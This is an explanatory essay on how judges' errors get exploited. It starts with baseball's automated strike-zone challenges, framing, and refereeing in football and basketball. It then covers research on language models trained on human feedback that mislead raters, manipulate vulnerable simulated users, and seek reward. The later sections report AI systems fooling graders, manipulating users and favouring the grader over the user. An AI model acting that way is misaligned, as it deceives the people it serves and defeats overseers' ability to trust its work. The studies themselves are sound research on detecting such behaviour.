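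Major league baseball introduced the automated ball-strike (ABS) challenge system in March 2026, ten days after Geraldo Perdomo struck out in Miami with no way to appeal. Umpires still call every pitch, but players can now appeal some of the calls to a set of cameras. KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* reports that in the playoffs that autumn, the Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto ended a game against Atlanta by getting a call overturned.

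### Two challenges and a new strike zone

MLB also redefined the strike zone for the new system as a flat rectangle, 17 inches wide, above the middle of home plate. According to Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, the top is at 53.5% of the batter's height and the bottom at 27%. For a six-foot batter, those are 38.5 and 19.4 inches above the ground. Umpires had judged the old zone by the batter's stance, so a batter who crouches now has a larger zone than before.

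*Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from the umpire-grading site Umpire Scorecards, calls the new system "a formal redefinition of what a strike is". In the terms of Hart's game, the league changed the scoring rule on the same day that it opened some of the scorer's rulings to appeal.

Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robot umpires are here* lists the other rules. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, by tapping his head immediately after the pitch, and nobody on the bench or elsewhere on the field may help him decide. A team that enters an extra inning with no challenges gets one. To stop anyone from passing players the answer, the league delays its pitch-location data, and the strike zone box on television doesn't label pitches as balls or strikes.

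### Who challenged, and how often they were right

The table compares the season up to mid-June with the whole regular season. The mid-June figures come from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026). The full-season figures come from KSL and the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026), with the catchers' number worked out by subtraction.

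| Who challenged | Challenges to mid-June | Overturned | Challenges, full season | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 2,296 | 59.4% | 5,610 | 59% |
| Batters | 2,064 | 47.4% | 4,765 | 49% |
| Pitchers | 92 | 34.8% | 182 | 40% |
| All | 4,452 | 53.3% | 10,557 | 54% |

Catchers crouch directly behind the plate, while batters see the pitch from the side and pitchers are still moving when it arrives. The gap between catchers and batters was expected, since *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026) had found a similar one in a minor league trial, where fielders won nearly 55% of their challenges and batters won 45%.

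These percentages don't measure how accurate umpires are, because players choose which calls to challenge. Cory Blaser, who called Perdomo out in Miami, had 64.1% of his challenged calls overturned, the third-highest rate among umpires with more than 100 challenges. Jansen Visconti had the lowest, at 42.2%. Blaser may have made more mistakes, or players may have challenged him only when they were sure.

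A successful challenge by a catcher or pitcher turns a ball into a strike, so only a batter's successful challenge can remove a strike that the catcher may have won by framing. Batters won about 2,300 challenges over the season, roughly one per game, while catchers and pitchers won about 3,350. Challenges therefore corrected more pitches wrongly called balls than pitches wrongly called strikes.

The challenge system also left most errors uncorrected. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* found that three weeks into the season, players were challenging 2.6% of ball and strike calls, or about four of the 156 in an average game. In 2025, umpires got a record 92.83% of calls right, according to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*. At that rate, they would miss about 11 calls per game, while challenges corrected 2.3. The comparison is rough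 because the 2025 figure uses the old strike zone, but it suggests that about four in five errors still stood.

### What a challenge is worth

MLB scores framing and challenging separately. Enmanuel De Jesus's pitch, with its 46% chance of a strike call, cost his catcher 0.46 strikes for framing. The catcher then challenged the call and won, which added 1.00 to his challenge score:

−0.46 + 1.00 = +0.54

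He would have had the same total if the umpire had initially called a strike, but all of it would have counted as framing.

Suppose instead that the pitch had just missed the zone and the umpire had called it a strike. If umpires also call that pitch a strike 46% of the time, the catcher gains 0.54 for framing. If the batter then challenges and wins, the pitch becomes a ball, but the catcher keeps his 0.54 because MLB bases the framing score on the umpire's first call. The league's framing scores still show how much catchers influence umpires, but they now overstate how many of the strikes gained by framing stand after challenges. Sports Info Solutions avoids this by leaving every challenged pitch out of its framing statistics, but this means a catcher who loses a true strike through clumsy framing can challenge the call and remove a pitch that would have lowered his score.

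Players also have to decide when a challenge is worth the risk. MLB's guide gives the confidence a player needs as

0.2 / (0.2 + v)

where v is the number of runs that overturning the call would gain. A player who is right with probability p gains v with that probability, and loses a challenge otherwise. The formula gives the point at which the two balance, if a lost challenge costs 0.2 runs.

How sure a batter should be before challenging depends heavily on the count. By the run values that Deshpande and Wyner estimated for the 2014 season, the call is worth about 0.06 runs with no balls and one strike, so a batter should challenge only if he is at least 77% sure. With a full count, the call is worth 0.54 runs and he needs to be only 27% sure. Batters who challenged on a full count won just 36.6% of the time up to mid-June, according to Baseball Reference, but by this formula many of those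 failed challenges were worth trying.

### Whether framing lost value

TSN's *What we've learned so far about ABS* (2026) gives the best early figures. In 2025, the top 30 framers saved an average of 0.704 runs per 100 innings by FanGraphs' estimate. Early in the 2026 season, the top 30 were saving 0.565, a drop of nearly 20%. An extra strike is worth 0.11 runs on average, so a top framer went from winning about six extra strikes per 100 innings to about five.

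A few weeks of data aren't enough to show how much value framing lost over the whole season. The players at the top of a short sample have usually been lucky too, which would make the real decline larger than it looks. Challenges also may not have caused the drop, since umpires might have become harder to influence for other reasons.

Clubs still valued good receiving. During 2026 the San Francisco Giants traded Patrick Bailey, one of the game's best framers, to the Cleveland Guardians for a first-round draft pick and a leading pitching prospect, according to Metsmerized Online, a fan site. But Bailey also prevented 5.1 runs through challenges over the season, the second most of any catcher in KSL's report, so Cleveland may not have wanted him for his framing alone.

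*The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?* (Porat-Gibsh, 2026) compared the main catchers of the 12 playoff teams. Realmuto's framing had almost no effect, but he won 63 of his 79 challenges, the best success rate of the group. Austin Wells of the New York Yankees was the best framer, saving 6.57 runs, and won 82 of 130 challenges, so a catcher can evidently be good at both framing and challenging.

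Some weak framers did very well at challenging calls. Tyler Stephenson of the Cincinnati Reds ranked 55th of 56 regular catchers for framing, at minus nine runs, according to ESPN's *2026-27 MLB free agency, trade grades*, but he won 68% of his challenges. Sports Info Solutions had suggested that this might happen because umpires wrongly call more of a weak framer's strikes balls, which gives him more mistakes to appeal, and probably more obvious ones. Stephenson's success at challenging may therefore be partly a result of his poor framing.

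In general, though, the two skills have shown little connection. Just Baseball's *The Fascinating Correlation Between Framing and ABS Results* (2026) looked at 51 catchers in spring training. Those with positive framing scores had won 62 of 104 challenges, and those with negative scores 82 of 136, or 60% for both groups. Just Baseball thought the tiny difference might mean that good framers come to believe their stolen strikes were real, but with so few challenges, even a gap of ten percentage points could easily have been chance. FanGraphs' *Do Catchers Challenge Well Where They Frame Well?* (2026) also concluded that they do not.

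Challenging makes up for only part of what a weak framer loses. Baseball Savant reports that, while his team still had a challenge, the average catcher recovered 40% of the runs available to him from umpires' mistakes. A challenge can win back a true strike that poor framing made look like a ball. But it can't win the strike a better framer might have got on a pitch two inches outside, because the cameras will show a ball.

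### How umpires' own zones moved

Umpires' calls changed too. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) compared calls up to April 25 in 2025 and 2026, using only batters who played in both seasons. It scaled each pitch's height to the batter's, estimated the chance of a strike at every location, and drew the zone's border where that chance was 50%. For a six-foot batter, the area inside the border fell from about 454 square inches to 439, and the 95% interval for the decrease was 8 to 22 square inches. The top of the zone dropped by about an inch and the bottom by about half an inch.

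FanGraphs then changed every challenged call back to the umpire's original decision and repeated the analysis. The zone had shrunk very slightly more, so overturned calls didn't cause the shrinkage, and umpires must have been calling fewer strikes themselves. The clearest change was in fastballs up to four inches above the new top of the zone. Umpires called 54.3% of them strikes in 2025 and 40.8% in 2026.

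Anyone who had learned the umpires' old habits now had a partly outdated model. Umpires used to call a noticeably smaller zone once the batter had two strikes, but that difference had nearly vanished. The zone was 8% smaller than before in counts without a strike, only 1% smaller with two strikes, and not meaningfully different with three balls. These estimates by count rest on much smaller samples, and FanGraphs was confident only that there was some effect.

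Umpires had to learn a new strike zone as well as work under the threat of an appeal, so it is hard to tell whether the threat made them more careful. The new zone had a lower top for most batters, and umpires would have had to call fewer high strikes even if nobody could challenge them. The Dodgers' manager, Dave Roberts, told an interviewer that umpires "bear down more" because nobody wants to be embarrassed, and Realmuto credited the immediate feedback.

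Most of the decline in generous calls also came before players could challenge calls in regular season games. FanSided (2026) found that called strikes along the outer edges of the zone fell from 2.3% of all pitches in 2022 to 1.6% in 2025, and to 1.5% a third of the way through 2026. FanSided took this as a sign that umpires had adjusted before the challenge system arrived. They might have, but the league had also tightened its standards for grading them in 2025.

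Parsons and colleagues could compare ballparks with and without cameras in the same seasons, but MLB introduced challenges almost everywhere at once. The only planned exception was one game at an Iowa ballpark without the equipment. There is also no consistent measure of accuracy across the change, because Umpire Scorecards judges calls from 2026 by the new zone and earlier calls by the old one.

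The rise in walks may have causes other than the new strike zone. Batters walked in 9.8% of their plate appearances in the first month, according to NBC Sports' *Players say MLB's robot umpires are shrinking the strike zone*, which would be the highest rate since 1950. TSN later put the rate at 9.4%, still a full point above the previous season. Pitchers usually have worse control in cold weather, and batters were also swinging less often. Called Third (2026), an unsigned analysis, first attributed the extra walks to pitchers, but after 17 more days of data it attributed 40% to 50% of them to the new zone.

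A better test would compare calls within the 2026 season, which would hold the definition of the zone constant. Statisticians could check whether framing gained more strikes on similar pitches, with the same catchers and umpires, when the batting team had no challenges left. They would still need to adjust for the inning and the score, because teams tend to run out of challenges late in games and after misjudging close pitches.

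### Strikes that nobody challenges

A ball wrongly called a strike stands unless the batter appeals, but he has a poor view, nobody may advise him, and a wrong appeal loses his team a challenge. On a pitch worth 0.06 runs, even a batter who is 70% sure that the umpire was wrong should not appeal. A catcher can therefore benefit from tricking the umpire on many pitches that aren't worth an appeal.

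Once the batting team has used up its challenges, it can't appeal. Rob Thomson, then Philadelphia's manager, predicted before the season that "the framing is back on" at that point. Teams tried to avoid running out. KSL reports that players made an average of 1,005 challenges in each of the first three innings and won 61% of them. In the ninth, they made 1,366 and won 40%. Early in the game, players seem to have saved their challenges for calls they were confident about. They could take more chances in the ninth because an unused challenge would soon be worthless.

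Some batters rarely challenge calls. Yandy Díaz of the Tampa Bay Rays came to bat 686 times in 2026 without making a single challenge. Andy Pages of the Dodgers lost 14 of his 25 challenges, and after he lost another in the playoffs, his manager barred him from making any more. Opposing catchers could then expect a ball wrongly called a strike against Pages to stand, because only the batter can challenge a called strike and the manager had told reporters about the ban.

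A catcher who wants to exploit the umpire now has a reason to model the batter as well, because he gains most on pitches where the umpire is likely to make a mistake and the batter is unlikely to challenge. Season totals don't show whether catchers think this way. Catchers might have framed every pitch as before and benefited from the mistakes that batters didn't challenge.

Some effort also went into learning the strike zone itself. Before each game, Realmuto received diagrams of opposing batters' individual strike zones, and the Phillies could program a batter's zone into their pitching machines. This helps players throw real strikes and recognise wrong calls, and it exploits nobody. The new zone does depend on a batter's measured height, which players might have a reason to influence, since a shorter batter has a smaller zone. Porat-Gibsh mentions reports that a few players' measured heights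 shifted slightly during the season, but that isn't evidence that anyone cheated.

### Video review and football's penalties

Baseball has also used video review for calls such as safe or out, and reviewers need clear and convincing evidence to overturn a call. In 2026, teams challenged 1,294 such calls. Reviewers let 28.4% of them stand because the video didn't clearly show whether the call was right or wrong.

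Football was similarly cautious when it added video assistants to its laws in 2018. They could intervene only for clear errors or serious missed incidents involving goals, penalties, straight red cards or mistaken identity.

This lowers the value of a dive for a penalty but not of a dive in midfield. In the earlier example, the first was worth 0.08 goals on average and the second 0.01. If video review reversed three-quarters of the wrongly awarded penalties, the penalty dive would be worth only 0.02 goals, while the midfield dive would still be worth 0.01. A player might also do better to wait for a slight touch and exaggerate it. A replay could expose a fall without contact, but it might not show that the referee was clearly wrong to think a real touch had brought the player down.

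The 2018 World Cup, the first with video review, had 29 penalties in 64 matches, compared with 13 in the same number of matches four years earlier. These totals don't show whether players dived less. Video review can remove penalties won by diving, but it also adds penalties for fouls and handballs that referees would have missed, so the total can rise even while diving succeeds less often. To measure diving, observers would have to classify falls before and after the change, using a method like David and colleagues'.

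### The NBA tells referees what to stop rewarding

Some National Basketball Association (NBA) shooters had become skilled at drawing fouls by leaning sideways into a defender or kicking out a leg as they shot. The contact was real, and referees often gave the shooter free throws. Before the 2021–22 season, the league told referees to stop rewarding such moves when the shooter made them only to draw a foul, and in some cases to penalise the shooter instead.

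The league changed how referees should interpret the contact, but gave them no better view of the play and gave players no right of appeal. That makes it debatable whether the shooters had exploited anyone's errors. On a strict reading of the old rules, the foul was correct because the defender had hit the shooter. The league disliked the way shooters had found to satisfy the rule, so it narrowed the rule.

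Teams averaged 21.8 free throw attempts per game in the season before the guidance and 21.9 in the season after it. These totals show no sign of an effect, but they include free throws for every kind of foul. Shooters who could no longer win free throws by leaning into defenders might have driven to the basket more often and drawn ordinary fouls instead. The season before was also unusual because the pandemic had shortened it and teams played many games in empty or nearly empty arenas. A count of the moves themselves, and of how referees ruled on each, would be needed to tell whether referees ignored the guidance or whether it worked but led players to draw other fouls.

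## Experiments with human raters

Experimenters have more control than sports leagues do, because they can randomly assign which judges see which version of a piece of work and check each verdict against a *gold label*, a trusted answer that the judge doesn't see. The simplest experiments measure what judges wrongly reward. More ambitious ones train a model to win approval and then measure whether people get worse at catching its mistakes.

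### Reviews padded with nothing

A reviewer can easily make a review longer without adding information. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, asked people who had reviewed for NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, to rate the quality of other people's reviews. They took one review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version that contained nothing new. To pad the reviews, they repeated the form's headings as introductory sentences, wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions, repeated the summary in other sections, and copied in the paper's abstract. The original reviews averaged 268 words and the padded ones 755.

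None of the 458 raters had handled the papers at the conference, so they couldn't recognise the original reviews. Each rater saw one version, chosen at random. On a 7-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. If one rater saw the original version of a review and another saw the padded one, the padded one had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, with ties split evenly. Without any bias, the chance would be 50%.

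The gap of 0.56 points is not much smaller than the typical difference between reviews. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a model to thousands of ordinary ratings from the conference. It divided each score into the quality of the review, the general leniency of the rater, and a remainder specific to that rating. The standard deviation of quality was about 0.76 points, so the gap from padding was nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation. This comparison may still make the raters look more reliable than they are, because the model counts whatever they agree on as quality, including any shared preference for length.

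Raters also scored four separate aspects of each review on a 5-point scale. Padding raised the coverage score most, by 0.83 points, and the understanding score least, by 0.25. The increase in coverage is the clearest error, because coverage means whether the review deals with everything it should, and repetition doesn't improve that. Raters who didn't know the paper may have found the copied abstract useful, but the reviewer deserves no credit for copying it.

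The raters were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and nothing depended on their scores. They might have taken more care if their scores had affected a reviewer's prize or promotion. Ratings can also reflect quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws and gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that had found more of the flaws. The researchers wrote the padding themselves, so they found a weakness that an optimiser could use but did not observe any reviewer exploiting it.

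AI developers have seen an optimiser exploit human evaluators. One language model, trained with a reward model that had learned from votes on a question-and-answer site, produced longer answers of lower quality.

### Liking the answer that agrees with you

Authors also rated the reviews of their own papers, and they tended to rate favourable reviews higher. Those reviews might simply have been better, so Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of ratings in which the same author had rated one review recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection of the same paper. The two reviews in each pair were of similar length, and people other than the author had scored them within a point of each other. Authors still rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher, two and a half times the effect of padding. They had nothing to gain by doing so, because the ratings did not influence which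 papers the conference accepted.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied cases in which a chatbot user has just stated an opinion. For example, a user might say that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. One answer might agree and explain why the wall stands out, while another might politely correct the myth. The team found that people, and reward models trained on people's choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one.

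Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the main experiments in that study used natural prompts, but the part with human judges used a prompt that explicitly told the model to deceive people. That part is therefore good evidence that people can fall for a misleading answer, but much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training would produce one.

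### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

The best-known case of a model that learned to fool its raters, and one of the oldest, comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). It described an early form of RLHF, developed with the AI company DeepMind, in which a person compared pairs of short video clips. The program repeatedly chose new pairs for the person to compare, selecting those where its prediction of the better clip was least certain.

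Training on human comparisons often worked well. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, but thought the resulting flip was much less elegant.

Another robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story, stress that the rater saw the scene from a single angle. From that angle, a hand in front of a ball can look like a hand around it, so the rater's mistake was reasonable. Theories of raters with partial observation describe this situation, in which the image leaves out a fact the rater needs.

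OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The researchers didn't have to change the training algorithm or find a more careful rater. But they could choose the right fix only because they had already noticed the trick, and in a simulation anyone can check where the hand is. They reported no figures for how often the trick appeared or how completely the lines removed it. Nothing in the account suggests that the robot had any representation of a person watching it. Blind selection would be enough to produce the trick, since the robot moved at random at first and raters preferred the clips that looked like grasping.

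### Wrong answers that people accept

A false grasp is easy to expose once someone thinks to look from the side. With language models, the worry is that people will miss errors even when they are looking for them. Wen and colleagues studied whether ordinary RLHF makes such errors more common.

They distinguished this from exploiting the reward model alone. In an earlier case, a program trained to summarise text learned to score well on an automatic measure of word overlap, but its summaries were barely readable, so anyone who read one would have rejected it. If a policy also fools people, nobody rejects its output, and developers may believe the model has improved.

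The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model chose one of two answers to a question and argued for it. The answer treated as correct came from three to five people who had answered without a time limit. The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

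The experiment went like this:

1. Wen and colleagues took two models with 7 billion parameters each and trained them to imitate human arguments and reference programs.
2. They chose a training reward. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests.
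3. They trained the models on these rewards with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
4. They drew 250 questions for each task and had people judge the models' answers from before and after this training.

There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the programming reward was a substitute that imitated the raters fairly well. In a pilot, people had checked programs mostly by writing simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two human raters. Human verdicts correlated less with the gold label, at 0.49. The raters' verdicts therefore depended more on whether a program passed a couple of easy tests than on whether it was correct.

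For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through a freelance marketplace, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. These raters had the full passage and three minutes to decide. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The researchers had initially hired 65 people but dropped 20 for reasons such as poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating, so the remaining raters were probably better than average.

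The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that judges accept as right. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
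| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The abstract says the false positive rate rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, both rates rose by about 60%. Raters accepted 30 of every 100 wrong programs before the training and 48 after it.

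Because correctness barely changed, we can estimate where the extra approval came from. If correctness is held constant, the figures for the task-specific reward model imply that raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones out of every 100 answers. Approval rose by only 6 points because these two errors partly cancelled out. In programming, almost all of the rise in approval came from wrong programs.

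Even before any reinforcement learning, the raters were wrong more than 40% of the time on the reading task, where random guessing between the two possible answers would be wrong 50% of the time. Their error rate was high partly because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection. The raters also had only three minutes to check a long passage.

### How the outputs changed

The raters' explanations of their verdicts give some idea of what fooled them. On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of the model's arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments stuck to one answer. In one case, it invented economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater wrote that they showed the answer was correct.

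After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled control flow. Raters who couldn't follow a program had to test it instead. They also tended to look for common mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. On one problem, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and a rater found the mistake by reading the code. The program written after training passed only 26.8%, but it passed every test the rater wrote.

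Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. Blind selection could produce the same result, because a program selected for passing two easy tests will often pass the easy tests people write.

A higher false positive rate could also have a harmless cause. As programs get better, their remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler and so harder to catch. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with the gold label itself as the reward and showed people a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the original rewards, so better work alone doesn't seem to explain the large increases.

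Laziness doesn't seem to explain the raters' errors either. Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the reward, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. The evidence for programming is weaker, because there were only ten raters and the increase was barely significant (p = 0.049).

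The experiment also tested whether a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, could detect the errors. Other researchers had built a probe that was almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment. The models may have had no internal record that their answers were wrong, as one would expect from blind selection, or the probe may have been too weak to find it.

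### The stories that the reward model never saw

Critics who later examined the experiment's code argued that the reading task was broken. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could not check whether an argument was true and could only reward it for sounding plausible. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but a reader could easily miss the implication.

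The policy also received only a small part of most stories, because the training code cut each one off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, to fit it into memory. The critics gave the full and shortened stories to GPT-4o, a more capable model, and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. When the critics repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question. Training could still make the policy more convincing, even though it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

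The critics then fixed the set-up for one case, the reading task with the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also had the policy reason before it answered, and rewrote the prompts to describe a checker that marks which quotations come from the story. Accuracy rose from 49% before reinforcement learning to 72% after it. In the original experiment, it had stayed at around 50%.

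This makes a large practical difference, because a model that is wrong less often can mislead people less often even if its remaining errors are more convincing. If raters accepted 70% of wrong answers, as they did after the original training, and 28% of answers were wrong, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model was wrong about half the time and raters accepted 47% of its wrong answers, which comes to about 23 per 100 answers.

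The critics also ran a version with the new model and prompts but the old shortened inputs. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the reward no longer rose as accuracy fell, so the shortened inputs can't be the only cause of that pattern. Something about the older model or the original prompts must have mattered as well, and the critics took this as a further sign that the original result was fragile.

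The reruns were done on a tight computing budget and covered only one of the three set-ups. They also didn't repeat the study with human raters, which was the main point of the original work. Without human raters, the reruns can't show whether a policy became better at convincing people while its accuracy stayed the same.

The original team defended the missing information as part of the design. In their view, a reward model without the story simulates a hurried judge, who can't check every argument a model produces against a long article. They added that training software often cuts long texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have the same problem. They hadn't asked the models to deceive anybody or trained them on examples of deception. They accepted that people could disagree about which deception counts as intended.

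A hurried judge is only partly comparable to a judge who has no passage. In three minutes she can still search the passage for a quotation and will sometimes catch a false one, so inventing quotations carries some risk with her and none with a judge who has no passage. The critics also noted that the earlier studies the team had followed gave their uninformed judges some help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that verified quotations.

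The measurements of human error are still valid. The reading raters had the whole passage and were paid to be right, yet they accepted far more wrong answers from the trained model. Training had fitted that model's answers to a reward model that was not given the passage, and the answers also persuaded people who had the passage but little time. Exploitation can therefore carry over from a reward model to people. However, the reading task does not show that *standard* RLHF has this effect, and the 24-point figure should not be used as an estimate of it, because a developer would normally give the passage to both models.

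The programming result is more credible. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code regardless of the raters. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The result is narrower than it may appear, because the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests that the researchers had chosen for their similarity to the ones raters write. It shows that training against a weak check can produce work that gets past people who use the same kind of check. It is still unknown whether a reward model trained on programmers' real verdicts would have the same weakness.

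### Users who can be manipulated

The model treated all of these raters the same way, but a policy that can tell its judges apart might not. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the chatbots could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

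An average over all users would hardly reveal such a policy. A developer who read 50 random conversations would find one with a vulnerable user on average, and would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. The behaviour depends on who the judge is, like that of the pitchers who threw to the edges for umpires of their own race. Reinforcement alone could still produce it if certain cues in a conversation tended to precede a reward. Because language models played the users, the experiment shows what training can produce when vulnerable users exist, but not how many there are or how real ones would react.

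### A drawer that stayed shut

In the experiments so far, a policy exploited people's mistakes, but *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) found that optimisation can go wrong even when the person is almost always right. The study used simulated robots that plan by searching. At each moment, the planner takes the movements that a basic, already trained policy would make, generates 256 random variations on them, and scores each one with a reward model. It then carries out the first step of a weighted average of the variations. A gentle search gives the variations fairly similar weights, while a hard search relies almost entirely on the highest-scoring ones.

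In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores. When he chose one clip as better, his choice matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The reward model trained on his labels predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy, the highest of any reward model Bakshi and Bose trained.

It was also the worst one to plan with. The table shows how often the arm opened the drawer.

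| Method | Drawer opened | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic policy, no planning | 10 of 10 | 898 |
| Hard search, true reward | 10 of 10 | 1,090 |
| Hard search, 500 synthetic labels | 11 of 20 | 504 |
| Gentle search, 300 human labels | 20 of 20 | 851 |
| Hard search, 300 human labels | 0 of 20 | 216 |

With the human labels and a hard search, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the drawer handle. Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to 55 pairs that the rater had marked "can't tell". When they trained a new reward model on all 300 pairs in their true order, the drawer opened in 6 runs out of 10. It opened just as often when they left out 55 pairs at random. When they left out the 55 undecided pairs instead, it never opened, even with the other pairs in perfect order. The failure therefore came from the missing comparisons rather than from the rater's few wrong choices.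 The planner had to choose between very similar movements, and the rater had given no information about those.

This did not show up in tests on ordinary examples. The reward model trained on 500 synthetic labels agreed with 88% of held-out labels, but its scores for the planner's candidate movements had a correlation of only 0.07 with the truth.

Bakshi and Bose also derived how far a search can be trusted. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the candidates, and let s measure how unevenly the planner weights them. Then the gain that the reward model promises can differ from the true gain by at most

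σ × s

If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best k of N candidates, s is √(N/k − 1). For the single best of 256, s is about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best candidate will score about 2.8 standard deviations above average, so an error spread of 0.18 standard deviations is enough to remove any guarantee that the choice is better than average. If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best 64, s is 1.7. Those candidates score, on average, only about 1.3 standard deviations above the overall average, but the guarantee holds until the error spread reaches 0.73.

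This is a worst case, in which the reward model overrates exactly the candidates the planner prefers. Real errors will usually fall between this case and the essay contest, where the judge's errors were independent of quality.

Human labels didn't always do worst. On a plate-sliding task, a hard search scored 1,066 with human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs. On a window task, searching helped with every set of labels Bakshi and Bose tried, though these were all synthetic. Their experiments are also small. The two researchers supplied the human labels for these tasks, the robots were simulated, and most results rest on 10 or 20 runs.

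Two of their repairs depended on which examples a person judged. In the first, they used half of 500 synthetic labels on movements the planner had produced, and the average score under hard search rose from 504 to 834. In the second, the planner decided how hard to search by first checking the reward model against 100 fresh comparisons. When the person who had supplied the original labels made these comparisons, he approved a reward model that shared his blind spot. The planner therefore overestimated the reward model's accuracy, and the drawer opened in 5 runs out of 10. With the other researcher's comparisons, the planner hardly searched and opened the drawer every time. The first researcher's comparisons also led to 10 successes out of 10 once the planner allowed for the many pairs he had called ties.

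## Tests of whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader

Trained models wrote faulty programs that passed human raters' tests, but the programs alone didn't show whether the models had predicted those tests or training had just kept whatever passed. Correct code is ambiguous too, since the model that wrote it may be aiming for correctness or for the grader's approval. These aims lead to different behaviour only when the grader is wrong or missing, so more examples of correct code won't reveal the model's aim while the grader is right.

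*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a program that played a video game. Its developers rewarded it for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. It scored the same as if it had learned to look for coins. To tell the two apart, someone would have to move the coin. The equivalent test for a model that might be reward-seeking is to change what it believes the grader rewards.

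### Why the belief can't just go in the prompt

Developers can't tell whether a model acts on its beliefs about a grader just by searching the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A model can think about a grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief that it never writes down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the method, reports results for two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 model. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about graders.

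Developers could also state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. This test exposed the o3 checkpoint that gave an even number to a user who wanted an odd one. But a model may not believe the prompt, or may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to the users.

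### Two copies with opposite beliefs

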